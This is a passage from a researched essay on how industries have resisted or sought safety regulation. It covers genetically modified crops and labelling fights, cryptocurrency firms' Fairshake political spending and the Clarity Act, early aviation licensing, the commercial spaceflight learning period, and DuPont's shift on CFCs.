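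Shoppers had little reason to object to the rules. The crops cut farmers' costs, but the savings did not noticeably lower the price of a biscuit that contained some soy. Shoppers could see a benefit in one product, a tomato paste that the British company Zeneca sold in 1996, prominently labeled as made from genetically altered tomatoes. It was cheaper than its competitors and outsold all of them that summer. The lower price was not enough to keep it on the shelves once supermarkets turned against genetically modified food, and it disappeared in 1999 along with other such products.

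Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg kept objecting to applications to approve genetically modified crops or asking for more data, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave the four countries' regulators scientific papers. One activist remembered the companies' applications as "really quite sketchy", though an opponent of the crops was likely to judge them harshly. By late 1998 approvals had stopped, and in June 1999 a group of governments, including France's, declared that they would block new ones.

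Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999, mostly in the United States. Growers, grain traders and food manufacturers all had a stake in the crops by the time the controversy reached American consumers.

### Six exporters against a treaty

Grain-exporting governments organized to stop Europe's approach from becoming international law. In the mid-1990s, members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity began negotiating a protocol on trade in living modified organisms, which include whole grain as well as seed. Under the central proposal, "advance informed agreement", exporters would need the importing country's consent before shipping. A broad version could have required consent for each cargo of maize or soybeans, even for animal feed.

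Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay formed a bloc in Miami in the summer of 1998 that became known as the Miami Group. *The Biosafety Protocol* (Pomerance, 2000) is an insider's account by Rafe Pomerance, who ran American policy on the talks until 1999. The group argued that the treaty was meant to protect wild species, so its consent procedure should cover organisms that would go into the environment, such as seeds and live fish, but not grain for processing. It also wanted a clause preserving World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which require countries to justify food safety barriers scientifically. The European Union wanted countries to be able to act as a precaution when the science was uncertain.

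Farmers can also plant grain meant for eating, which weakened the group's distinction between the two uses. In 2002, Zimbabwe refused thousands of tons of American food aid, partly because it worried that farmers would plant the maize and lose their exports to Europe.

Such treaties normally need consensus, so six countries could block the rest. At Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, they rejected a text that about 125 other countries had accepted, according to Multinational Monitor (1999), a magazine critical of large companies. The final round, in Montreal, brought together 133 governments, according to IISD's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000). They adopted the Cartagena Protocol on 29 January 2000. It limited the consent procedure to organisms meant for release, let grain exporters share information through a central clearing house instead, and postponed detailed labelling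 of grain shipments. Its preamble states that the protocol does not change countries' rights under other treaties but is not subordinate to those treaties either.

The exporters therefore won their main point but made concessions on precaution. The United States had led the fight over the treaty even though it could not sign it, because it had never joined the underlying convention. The Miami Group is a borderline case of organized opposition. It had a shared argument and demand, and government staff, but it was a negotiating bloc with no office of its own. It also could not make anyone buy the grain, and Pomerance conceded in 2000 that "the market is speaking louder than any rules-based approach".

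### The case at the World Trade Organization

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's halt to approvals at the WTO. American maize growers said the closed market was costing them more than $200 million a year. The US trade representative, Robert Zoellick, had toured Africa to find allies, and Egypt joined the announcement but soon withdrew.

The WTO panel published its ruling in September 2006. It found that the European Union had caused "undue delay" through an undeclared moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and in its handling of 24 of the 27 individual products at issue. It also ruled against bans in six member states because no proper risk assessment supported them. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or whether Europe could require approval before sale.

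The exporters won a ruling that Europe had broken trade rules, but it changed little on European farms because it did not make governments or customers willing to accept modified crops. The EU had begun approving products again in 2004, mostly imports for food and animal feed. Farmers there can legally grow only one modified crop, a Bt maize planted mainly in Spain. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban cultivation on grounds other than safety, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory.

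### The American labelling campaigns

After failing to persuade the FDA, American campaigners sought labelling laws from voters and state legislatures. Labelling is a borderline safety rule, because the FDA considered modified foods as safe as others and many supporters argued for a right to know rather than protection from harm. The companies still treated it as a threat, because labels might frighten American shoppers as the supermarkets' announcements had frightened Europeans.

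California's Proposition 37, on the ballot in November 2012, would have required labels on many genetically modified foods sold in shops. Polls in September showed about three in five voters in favour. Opponents then spent heavily, for a total of about $46 million against about $9 million by supporters. Monsanto gave the most, roughly $8 million, and other seed companies and large food manufacturers also contributed. The campaign's advertisements against the measure warned of lawsuits, higher grocery bills and arbitrary exemptions. The measure lost with 48.6 per cent of the vote. Similar measures failed narrowly in Washington State in 2013 and by 837 votes in Oregon in 2014.

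The large swing in California suggests that the money mattered, although support for ballot measures often falls as the vote approaches. Who the donors were is a more telling difference from Europe. American food manufacturers already used modified maize and soy throughout their products, so the labelling requirement would have affected nearly all of them.

Food companies that opposed labels on genetically modified food did not want their customers to notice. In Washington State, the Grocery Manufacturers Association collected money from its members and gave it to the campaign against labeling in its own name. The state's attorney general sued, and in 2016 a judge fined the association $18 million for concealing the donors.

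Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in 2014, so the companies could not defeat it in a referendum. They sued, but a federal judge refused to suspend the law, which was due to take effect on 1 July 2016. Vermont has a small population, but national brands would have needed either separate packaging for the state or new labels everywhere. The industry turned to Congress. In July 2015 the House voted 275–150 to bar state labelling laws and keep labelling voluntary, but the bill stalled in the Senate in March 2016.

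By then the coalition was breaking up. Campbell Soup had come out for a mandatory national label in January 2016, and General Mills and other manufacturers soon said they would label products nationwide to comply with Vermont's law. Congress passed a compromise in July, by 63–30 in the Senate and 306–117 in the House, and President Obama signed it four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. The food companies had to accept mandatory disclosure of modified ingredients because Vermont's law had made inaction expensive, but they could disclose them through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. States could no longer require labels of their own. Cigarette companies had obtained a similar bargain in 1965, when Congress required a mild federal warning and barred stricter ones.

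### What scientists have found

Genetically modified crops on the market appear to be as safe to eat as conventional ones. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found that they posed no higher risk to human health, and found no conclusive proof that they had caused environmental problems. It did describe weeds' evolved resistance to the herbicide used on many of the crops as a serious farming problem. The European Commission reached a similar view on safety in 2010, after 25 years of research that it had funded.

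Miller and Conko use such findings to argue that regulators focus on the wrong plants. Since the 1950s, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to produce random mutations, and these varieties usually escape special review. Ordinary breeding has also produced squash, potatoes and celery with dangerous levels of natural toxins. Adding one known gene is more predictable, they argue, so a rule triggered by genetic engineering scrutinizes the more precise method most heavily. This is a strong objection to rules based on the breeding method, but a weaker one to reviewing new traits. The National Academies recommended safety testing for plants with novel characteristics, however breeders make them. The findings also don't address objections to seed patents or to the power of a few companies.

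### The rules in 2026

The European Union has moved partway towards the American approach. New genomic techniques, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, can change a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that plants made this way fell under the rules for genetically modified organisms. Seed companies, farm organizations and many plant scientists then pressed for a new law. The European Commission proposed one in 2023, and Parliament and the member states adopted it on 17 June 2026.

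The law took effect in July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and the old rules cover these plants until then. It creates two categories. Regulators will treat plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced like conventional plants, after verifying that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, an authorization and a label. The two main traits engineered into crops in the 1990s were herbicide tolerance and insecticide production. At Parliament's request, plants engineered for either trait cannot enter the lighter category, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

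This time the food chain was united, and ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 European agricultural and food organizations jointly welcomed the EU law on new genomic techniques (NGTs). AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) describes the law as the model that Bayer (which bought Monsanto in 2018), Syngenta and Corteva had long sought. Campaigners object that the law's more lightly regulated category removes labels and traceability from food, and that patents will strengthen the largest seed companies.

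In the United States, the three agencies given oversight of modified crops in 1986 still share it under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Department of Agriculture exempted many gene-edited plants from review in 2020, but a federal court struck down that rule in December 2024, which restored the older permit system. The national disclosure rule for food, in force since 2022, uses the word "bioengineered" instead of "genetically modified". In October 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the department had wrongly exempted highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, in which tests can't detect modified DNA.

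## How did cryptocurrency firms turn a regulatory threat into an election machine?

In June 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American investment markets, sued the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance and Coinbase. Within a year, three companies and their leaders had given about $135 million to a super PAC called Fairshake. Seed and food companies had spent their money on defeating ballot measures, but the cryptocurrency firms spent theirs on influencing who was elected to Congress, because they wanted it to replace the rules the SEC was enforcing.

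### What the rules would have protected

A cryptocurrency is a digital token whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep synchronized. Most people buy tokens through an exchange, a company that matches buyers with sellers and usually holds the tokens for them.

American law treats shares, bonds and similar investments as securities. Anyone who sells securities to the public must disclose finances and risks, and a business that trades them for customers must register. In the stock market, separate firms usually run the exchange, deal with customers and hold their assets, which makes it harder for a firm to gamble with its customers' money or trade against them. A crypto exchange often does all three jobs. Regulators also worried about stablecoins, tokens meant to stay worth one dollar. One of them, TerraUSD, collapsed within days in May 2022 along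 with a linked token, wiping out about $40 billion.

The firms feared a test that the Supreme Court set in 1946, under which a deal is a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC under President Biden, believed that the vast majority of tokens met this test. Bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, did not, because no company stands behind it. On his view, an exchange would have had to drop most of its other tokens or get their issuers to register, and some tokens no longer had an issuer who could. The test therefore threatened an exchange like Coinbase much more than a firm that dealt only in Bitcoin.

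### A divided industry

*Crypto has become one of the most powerful forces in political donations* (Schwartz, 2024) says cryptocurrency was created to exist outside the political system. Crypto companies were slow to lobby together. They had trade groups, but Coinbase left one of the main ones, the Blockchain Association, in 2020 after the association admitted Binance's American arm. Many Bitcoin supporters also agreed with the SEC that other tokens were unregistered securities.

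In August 2021 the Senate added a tax-reporting duty for crypto "brokers" to a large infrastructure bill. The wording was broad enough to cover some software developers. Trade groups and users called Senate offices in large numbers, and senators from both parties agreed on narrower wording, but one senator's objection blocked it and the broad version became law.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX, then became the industry's best-known lobbyist. FTX backed a Senate bill that would have given much of the oversight to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a far smaller agency than the SEC. Developers of decentralized finance, software that lets people trade without a company in the middle, thought the bill would suit FTX and cripple them. The dispute was unresolved when FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, much of which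 had gone to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. According to *Cryptobros United*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, prosecutors also accused him of making tens of millions of dollars in illegal donations to both parties, a charge they later dropped. The industry had lost its main lobbyist, and politicians were embarrassed to have taken his money.

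### Did enforcement replace rule-making?

In June 2023, the SEC sued both Binance and Coinbase. It accused Binance of mishandling customers' money as well as failing to register. It argued that Coinbase was running an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency, and that at least 13 of the tokens Coinbase traded were securities, but it did not accuse the company of taking anything.

Coinbase replied that the old rules did not fit and that the SEC was punishing companies instead of writing new ones. A token may have no management to file accounts, and its buyers may want to use it on a network rather than own part of a business. Coinbase had formally asked the SEC for new rules in July 2022, and the agency refused in December 2023. In January 2025 a federal appeals court found that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal. The firms could also point to a July 2023 ruling in the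 SEC's older case against Ripple, a payments company. The judge decided that Ripple had broken the law by selling its token directly to institutions, but not by selling it to anonymous buyers on exchanges.

Investor-protection groups answered that Congress had written the securities laws broadly so that sellers could not escape them by inventing a new product. They said the firms understood the rules but could not follow them without giving up a profitable mix of businesses. In March 2024 a judge allowed most of the SEC's case against Coinbase to go ahead, which suggested that the agency's reading of the law was at least plausible. The firms had a good point about disclosure, since a company's annual report is a poor model for a network that nobody runs. Their argument about exchanges was weaker, because FTX's customers had needed the ordinary protection of having someone other than the exchange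 hold their assets.

### Where Fairshake's money came from

Follow the Crypto's *FairShake*, a tracker based on official filings, dates the committee's registration to 23 March 2023, the day after Coinbase disclosed that SEC staff intended to recommend charges. Planning must have begun earlier, and the large donations came only after the lawsuits. By autumn 2024, Coinbase, Ripple, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and their leaders had given about 83 per cent of the committee's $162 million.

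The timing of their gifts suggests that these donors got around the free-rider problem by agreeing to match one another, which is easy with three donors who can all read the filings. In December 2023 Coinbase gave $15.5 million, Ripple gave $20 million, and Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave $14 million between them. In the second half of May 2024 each of the three gave about $25 million. Smaller companies, such as the exchange Kraken and the stablecoin issuer Circle, gave about $1 million each. According to Public Citizen, four of the eight companies that had given directly to crypto super PACs by May 2024 had settled with the SEC or faced its charges.

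The industry also sought public support. In August 2023, Coinbase launched Stand With Crypto, a membership group that grades politicians from A to F and urges members to contact them. The group claims more than two million members, but joining is free and takes a few seconds, and Coinbase promoted it to its own customers, so the number is weak evidence of how many people would vote on the issue. A Federal Reserve survey found that 7 per cent of American adults had held or used cryptocurrency in 2023. The Blockchain Association and a Texas trade group also sued over an SEC rule that would have made some crypto traders register as dealers, and a federal judge struck it down in November 2024.

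### How the method works

Fairshake disclosed its funds before spending most of them. ProPublica's *Fairshake YEAR-END Filings* records $66.8 million in hand at the end of 2023, which every candidate could see before the first congressional primaries. Fairshake started 2026 with $193 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A large unspent fund can worry hundreds of candidates, far more than a campaign donation influences, because none of them knows who will be the target.

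Fairshake spent on both parties, passing much of its money to two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. Voters in Democratic primaries therefore saw advertisements from a committee that seemed to belong to the party. The Washington Times (2024) observed that the spending aimed more to help the industry's friends and remove its enemies than to decide which party ran Congress. Funding both sides also gave Democrats a reason to help the industry, which they would not have had if the fund had backed only Republicans.

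The advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency, because few voters cared about it and many who did were suspicious of it. In early 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million in California's Senate primary to oppose Katie Porter, a House Democrat and ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had criticized the industry. Its commercials accused Porter of taking campaign money from executives at drug, oil and banking companies. They named Fairshake as the sponsor, as the law requires, but most voters would not have connected that name with cryptocurrency.

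In most races, the committees spent fairly small sums on candidates who were going to win anyway, a strategy that White (2026) describes as "back the winners" in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. This gave the winners a reason to be grateful and let the committees advertise a high success rate. White, a writer critical of the industry, notes that Fairshake claimed to have won 91 per cent of its races in 2024. The threat came from the expensive defeats of a few candidates it opposed, which made the fund look more dangerous than its success rate alone could. Political committees for the AI industry later copied this model, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

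### Did the money decide the 2024 races?

The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025) shows that the three committees spent $133 million on independent expenditures in the 2023–24 election cycle. Defend American Jobs accounted for $57.8 million, Fairshake for $40.7 million and Protect Progress for $34.5 million. The largest sums in 2024 and 2026 went to these Senate races:

| Race | Crypto spending | Result |
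|---|---|---|
| California primary, 2024 | About $10 million against Katie Porter (D) | Porter lost |
| Ohio, 2024 | About $40 million for Bernie Moreno (R) | Moreno won |
| Michigan and Arizona, 2024 | About $10 million each for Elissa Slotkin (D) and Ruben Gallego (D) | Both won |
| Illinois primary, 2026 | $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton (D) | Stratton won |
| Nebraska, 2026 | $13.5 million against Dan Osborn (independent) | Osborn lost |
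| Ohio, 2026 | About $64 million against Sherrod Brown (D) and for Jon Husted (R) | Brown won |

Fairshake made its reputation in the 2024 Ohio Senate race. Sherrod Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which handles securities law, and had been one of the industry's sharpest critics. Bloomberg (2024) reported that his opponent, Moreno, a former car dealer who had founded a blockchain company, erased Brown's six-point lead while Fairshake spent about $40 million supporting Moreno. After Moreno won, Fairshake said of Brown that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate".

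It is hard to prove that Fairshake's advertising decided the Senate races in Ohio or California. Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the same day that Moreno won by less than 4. Many undecided voters were Republicans who would probably have backed Moreno anyway, and other groups also spent heavily in the race, the most expensive congressional contest of the year. Still, $40 million of advertising might have mattered in a race that close. In California, Porter finished a distant third, behind two candidates who each had about twice as many votes, so Fairshake's advertisements probably widened her loss but did not cause it.

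Political scientists generally find that television advertising moves few votes in a general election and more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. No careful study has yet isolated the effect of crypto money. Politicians' beliefs about that effect may have mattered more than the effect itself. In May 2024, well before Brown's defeat, 71 House Democrats voted for a crypto bill that the SEC's chair opposed. Some of them surely agreed with the bill on the merits, and some may have feared the kind of spending that Porter had faced.

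### What the firms won in 2025

The SEC began dropping its opposition to crypto within weeks of President Trump's return to office. It set up a task force to write rules for the industry, dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, and later dropped its cases against Kraken and Binance. In the Coinbase case, it said it was reforming its approach and had not judged the merits of its claims. Its long court case against Ripple ended in August, with the $125 million penalty still in place.

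Fairshake deserves little credit for this, because it had stayed out of the presidential race and the SEC's direction depended on whom the president appointed. But several of its donors had supported Trump separately, and he had promised crypto supporters at a conference in July 2024 that he would fire Gensler.

Congress then passed the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on 18 July 2025. It requires companies that issue stablecoins to obtain a licence, back every token with a dollar's worth of cash or safe short-term assets such as Treasury bills, and publish a monthly breakdown of these reserves. It also gives holders priority over other creditors if an issuer fails. The industry wanted the law because it kept stablecoins outside the SEC's authority, and because the reserve rules cost a well-run issuer little and made its tokens more respectable. The Senate approved it by 68 votes to 30, with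 18 Democrats in favour, and the House by 308 to 122. Critics thought it too weak to prevent runs, and objected that the president's family was launching its own stablecoin.

### Banks against exchanges

The GENIUS Act bars stablecoin issuers from paying interest. Banks wanted this provision because they feared losing deposits, which they use to make loans. If customers move money into tokens that pay more than a current account, banks have less to lend, especially in small towns that rely on local banks. But the law did not clearly stop an exchange from paying "rewards" to customers who held another company's stablecoin. Coinbase paid rewards on USDC, Circle's stablecoin, and earned a share of the interest on the reserves behind it.

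The banks tried to use the Clarity Act, the industry's larger bill, to close the gap. The bill would have settled which tokens count as securities and divided oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, giving the CFTC most of the market. The House passed a version in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. In January 2026, the day before a Senate committee was due to vote on its own draft, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, withdrew the company's support, partly over limits on rewards, and the committee postponed the vote. Ripple, Kraken and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep going because settling the status of tokens mattered more to them than protecting Coinbase's income from stablecoins.

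The industry's donors also disagreed about whether to favor one party. Tradebytes (2026) reports that the crypto committees outside Fairshake leaned Republican. Republicans complained that Fairshake was too even-handed. Brown was running again in Ohio, for the seat JD Vance had left to become vice president, and had softened his tone on crypto. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reported in May that Republicans were alarmed because Fairshake had not yet said whether it would oppose him.

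### The Clarity Act and the 2026 elections

By September Coinbase was again urging senators to pass the Clarity Act. "Whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated," Ryan VanGrack, its vice chair, said in NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). He had a point, because without a law the rules could change with each president, as they had in 2025. Critics told NPR that giving the CFTC most of the power was a way to avoid serious scrutiny. The industry denied this.

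On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported that every Democrat and four Republicans voted against it. One of the four, Thom Tillis, had switched his vote for procedural reasons. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), an account hostile to the industry, reports that the other three cited the bill's possible effect on lending by community banks. The fund was built to make senators of both parties nervous, but it did not win over any Democrats. Davis-Diver attributes the party's unity to anger about the Trump family's crypto ventures, and points out that even Jon Ossoff, who faced a difficult re-election in Georgia, voted no.

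The elections seven weeks later went worse for the industry. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) puts total spending by crypto committees at about $170 million. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats, so the network was no longer close to even-handed. It had decided to oppose Brown after all, but he won decisively, and Democrats took control of Congress.

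The two Ohio races are the best available test of Fairshake's power, because the state and the target were the same. The industry spent about $40 million against Brown in 2024, when he lost, and about $64 million in 2026, when he won. His opponents and other circumstances differed, but the comparison suggests that the national mood mattered more than the industry's money. Fairshake may have taken credit in 2024 for a result that was mostly due to a good year for Republicans.

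A Fairshake spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. It also backed Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. The committees did better in primaries and helped Pete Ricketts, a friendly member of the Senate Banking Committee, keep his Nebraska seat.

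Lang and Price (2026) reported in *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* that some progressive candidates had successfully attacked Democratic primary rivals over their links to crypto. Opponents could now campaign against the industry's money, even though its own advertisements avoided the subject of crypto.

The Clarity Act will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, 2026). The industry will then have to start again with a Democratic Congress that may investigate the president's crypto businesses. Two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, have raised the possibility of a revised bill in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027*, 2026). The crypto committees finished the campaign with roughly $90 million unspent.

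## When has an industry accepted or asked for its own safety rules?

Coinbase's 2026 argument that everyone should want crypto regulated has precedents. Industries have asked for safety rules, or stopped fighting them, when a rule offered something they could not get on their own. Early American airlines wanted passengers and insurers to trust them. DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-depleting chemicals, wanted its foreign rivals to face the same limits. American chemical companies wanted to keep their export customers under a treaty on chemical weapons. Each case can be compared with either a related industry that resisted or the same company a few years earlier.

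### Why aviation companies asked for federal licences

In the early 1920s an American could build an aeroplane, sell it and carry passengers in it without a federal licence. According to the Coolidge Foundation, the new airlines had inadequate aircraft, no liability insurance and no network of airports, and the public was sceptical. Manufacturers distrusted one another and competed desperately for a tiny market. Passengers could not tell careful companies from careless ones, so a crash by a careless pilot frightened every company's customers. A voluntary code would not have solved this, since careless pilots could have ignored it.

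Aviation leaders asked Washington for regulation because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action, according to a short history by the FAA (2012), today's aviation regulator. In late 1925 a presidential board under the banker Dwight Morrow recommended that the government license pilots and inspect aircraft. It also recommended building and maintaining navigation aids and spending more on aeronautics, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*.

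The U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act* (1926), which President Coolidge signed on 20 May 1926, required the secretary of commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. But the first duty it listed was "to foster air commerce", for example by encouraging airports and studying how the industry could grow. The same law gave airlines both licensing and public services that were worth a lot of money to them.

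Advocates of states' rights objected, but their complaint was about which government should regulate. Barnstormers probably had the most to lose, because they sold rides in surplus army planes that would have had trouble passing an inspection. They worked alone and moved from town to town, so the free-rider problem would have made it hard for them to organize.

The aviation industry had asked for regulation, but aircraft makers later tried to loosen the rules that put off buyers, while leaving the licensing system in place. Around 1930, when sales were poor, about 100 manufacturers and operators met the official in charge of aviation to discuss changes. Time's *Aeronautics* reported that aircraft makers wanted students to be allowed flying lessons without a permit or a medical examination, and wanted cheaper examinations for private pilots.

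### Why spaceflight companies asked Congress to wait

Companies that fly people into space have taken the opposite position. In the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, Congress barred the FAA for eight years from making rules to protect passengers, a pause known as the learning period. SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period* explains that Congress did not want to stifle a new business and thought regulators should see enough flights before deciding what rules to write. In the meantime, passengers give informed consent. The company must tell them that spaceflight is risky and that the government has not certified the spacecraft.

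Despite the bar on passenger safety rules, the FAA still licenses launches to protect people on the ground, and it can set requirements for crew members for the same reason. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, the FAA can restrict a design or practice to protect passengers only after that design or practice has caused a serious or fatal injury or created a high risk of one.

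Passenger flights took much longer to begin than expected, and Congress extended the bar, which was originally due to expire in 2012, several times. In May 2024, the Senate voted 88 to 4 and the House 387 to 26 for a bill that moved the end date to 1 January 2025 (SpaceNews, 2024). That December Congress moved it to 1 January 2028, the current date, by which time a pause planned for eight years will have lasted about 23. Both extensions were small parts of very large bills, so the votes are weak evidence of what members thought of the bar itself.

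The FAA wanted the bar on passenger safety rules to expire. It said in 2023 that it would need about five years to finish a rule, so companies would have had plenty of warning. The main industry groups wanted to wait until the industry was more mature, had a shared body of safety knowledge, and had made more progress on voluntary standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. The RAND Corporation, a research organization that the FAA hired for an independent assessment, found some progress on those standards but reported a consensus that "significant work remains to be done". It recommended letting the bar end. A bill in the U.S. Congress would instead have blocked passenger rules until the FAA had processed two years of applications on time.

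Aviation in 1926 and spaceflight in 2004 were both young industries, and supporters of each law argued that it would help the business grow. A government certificate was more useful to airlines, because the ordinary travellers they needed were afraid of flying. Certification would probably win space companies few extra customers, because they sell a small number of seats to wealthy people who expect danger, or carry astronauts for NASA, which sets its own safety requirements.

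Space companies also receive government help without accepting passenger safety rules in return. The government promises to pay third-party claims that exceed the insurance a launch company must carry, up to a much higher limit. The December 2024 law extended that promise to September 2028, along with the ban on passenger safety rules, SpaceNews reported.

The companies' argument about experience was reasonable in 2004, when there was almost nothing to learn from. The regulators of 1926, by contrast, had years of crashes to study. The argument has become weaker with each extension. The FAA needs several years to write a rule, so it could begin now and use what it learns from flights along the way.

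### How DuPont and the CFC industry changed sides

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

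DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and asked for two or three years to do that research. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumers did not wait for the research. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would give up CFC aerosols, and the US government then phased out most aerosol uses. European governments mostly did not follow. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because the United States acted alone. Their unused capacity kept the real price of CFCs flat for more than a decade.

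In 1980 the EPA proposed extending controls on CFCs to other uses and eventually banning the chemicals. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, whose members were CFC producers and companies that used CFCs in their products. The Alliance resembled organized opposition, but it soon had little to oppose. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from about 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had no interest in new rules. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

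British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In the spring of 1986 environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFCs, and EPA officials said that only an 85 per cent reduction would stop chlorine from building up. That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to model what would happen if CFC use kept growing. Nearly every scenario showed significant ozone loss. In September the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, announced its support for an international limit on CFCs, and DuPont then did the same.

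DuPont changed its position less than is often claimed. In its 1986 statement, it still saw no immediate danger at current levels of emissions, but argued that nobody could say what rate of growth was safe and that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It wanted to limit emissions worldwide rather than cut them. A year later, when 46 countries agreed in Montreal to halve production by the end of the century, a company spokeswoman said the cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard". The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported her comment and an Alliance estimate that even a freeze would cost the United States $1 billion.

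DuPont accepted the Montreal Protocol because it preferred a weakened treaty to a faster phase-out under American law. In March 1988 an expert panel found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6 per cent in winter. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. At a meeting in London in 1990, governments agreed to end production by 2000.

### Which cause mattered most?

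Participants and critics disagree about why DuPont came to support controls. Diplomats credited a new environmental awareness, DuPont said it had followed the science, and others have pointed to profit. A cause that was already present in 1980, when DuPont was organizing against controls, can't by itself explain why it supported them in 1986.

By 1980 DuPont had identified several substitutes for CFCs, but they would have cost five to ten times as much, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, or two to five times as much, according to DuPont's spokeswoman in 1987. Nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal, so only a government limit could create a market. Customers had little reason to fight the higher price, since the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. The substitutes therefore made a limit bearable for DuPont, but they did not lead the company to ask for one.

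DuPont's market position also gave it a reason to support limits on Freon, which had been barely profitable since the late 1970s. The replacement chemicals required difficult engineering and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which few competitors could manage, so DuPont could expect higher margins on them. European producers suspected that it had made a technical breakthrough. In Kennard's model, a firm with this kind of advantage lobbies for a costly rule, and Philip Morris made a similar calculation about the 2009 tobacco law. But DuPont had most of these advantages in 1980 too, so they may not fully explain why it later supported limits.

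Expiring patents are probably the weakest explanation for DuPont's turn against CFCs, though a popular one. Company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence. They had an obvious reason to say so, but the dates support their account. Researchers at General Motors discovered these refrigerants in the 1920s, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the original ones would have expired by about 1950, well before DuPont changed its position. The prospect of profits from new patents on ways of making the substitutes may have attracted DuPont, but that is a separate explanation.

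The threat of rules that applied only in the United States did grow. In 1980 the industry defeated the EPA's proposal, but by 1986 Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Drahos expects an industry to stop resisting in that situation. DuPont had also learned in the 1970s what it cost to obey a rule that European competitors could ignore. In 1987 it was still telling Congress that there was no crisis that required "unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace. Other exporters have reacted in the same way. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) describes how German carmakers lobbied for Europe-wide limits on exhaust gases after Germany had required catalytic converters at home.

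The ozone hole made that threat credible. It frightened the public in a way that forecasts of gradual thinning had not, even though scientists in 1986 were still arguing about whether chlorine from CFCs or some natural process had caused it.

DuPont most likely moved when it did because the ozone hole had revived the prospect of American rules, and took the position it did because of its substitutes and market position. A company without those advantages would have had more reason to keep fighting. Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on DuPont's economic interests, but their interviews with company officials can't settle the question. Science explains the 1988 decision better than the 1986 one, since DuPont reacted to the panel's findings within days. Even then, an executive argued for announcing quickly so that DuPont would get the credit before its rivals did.

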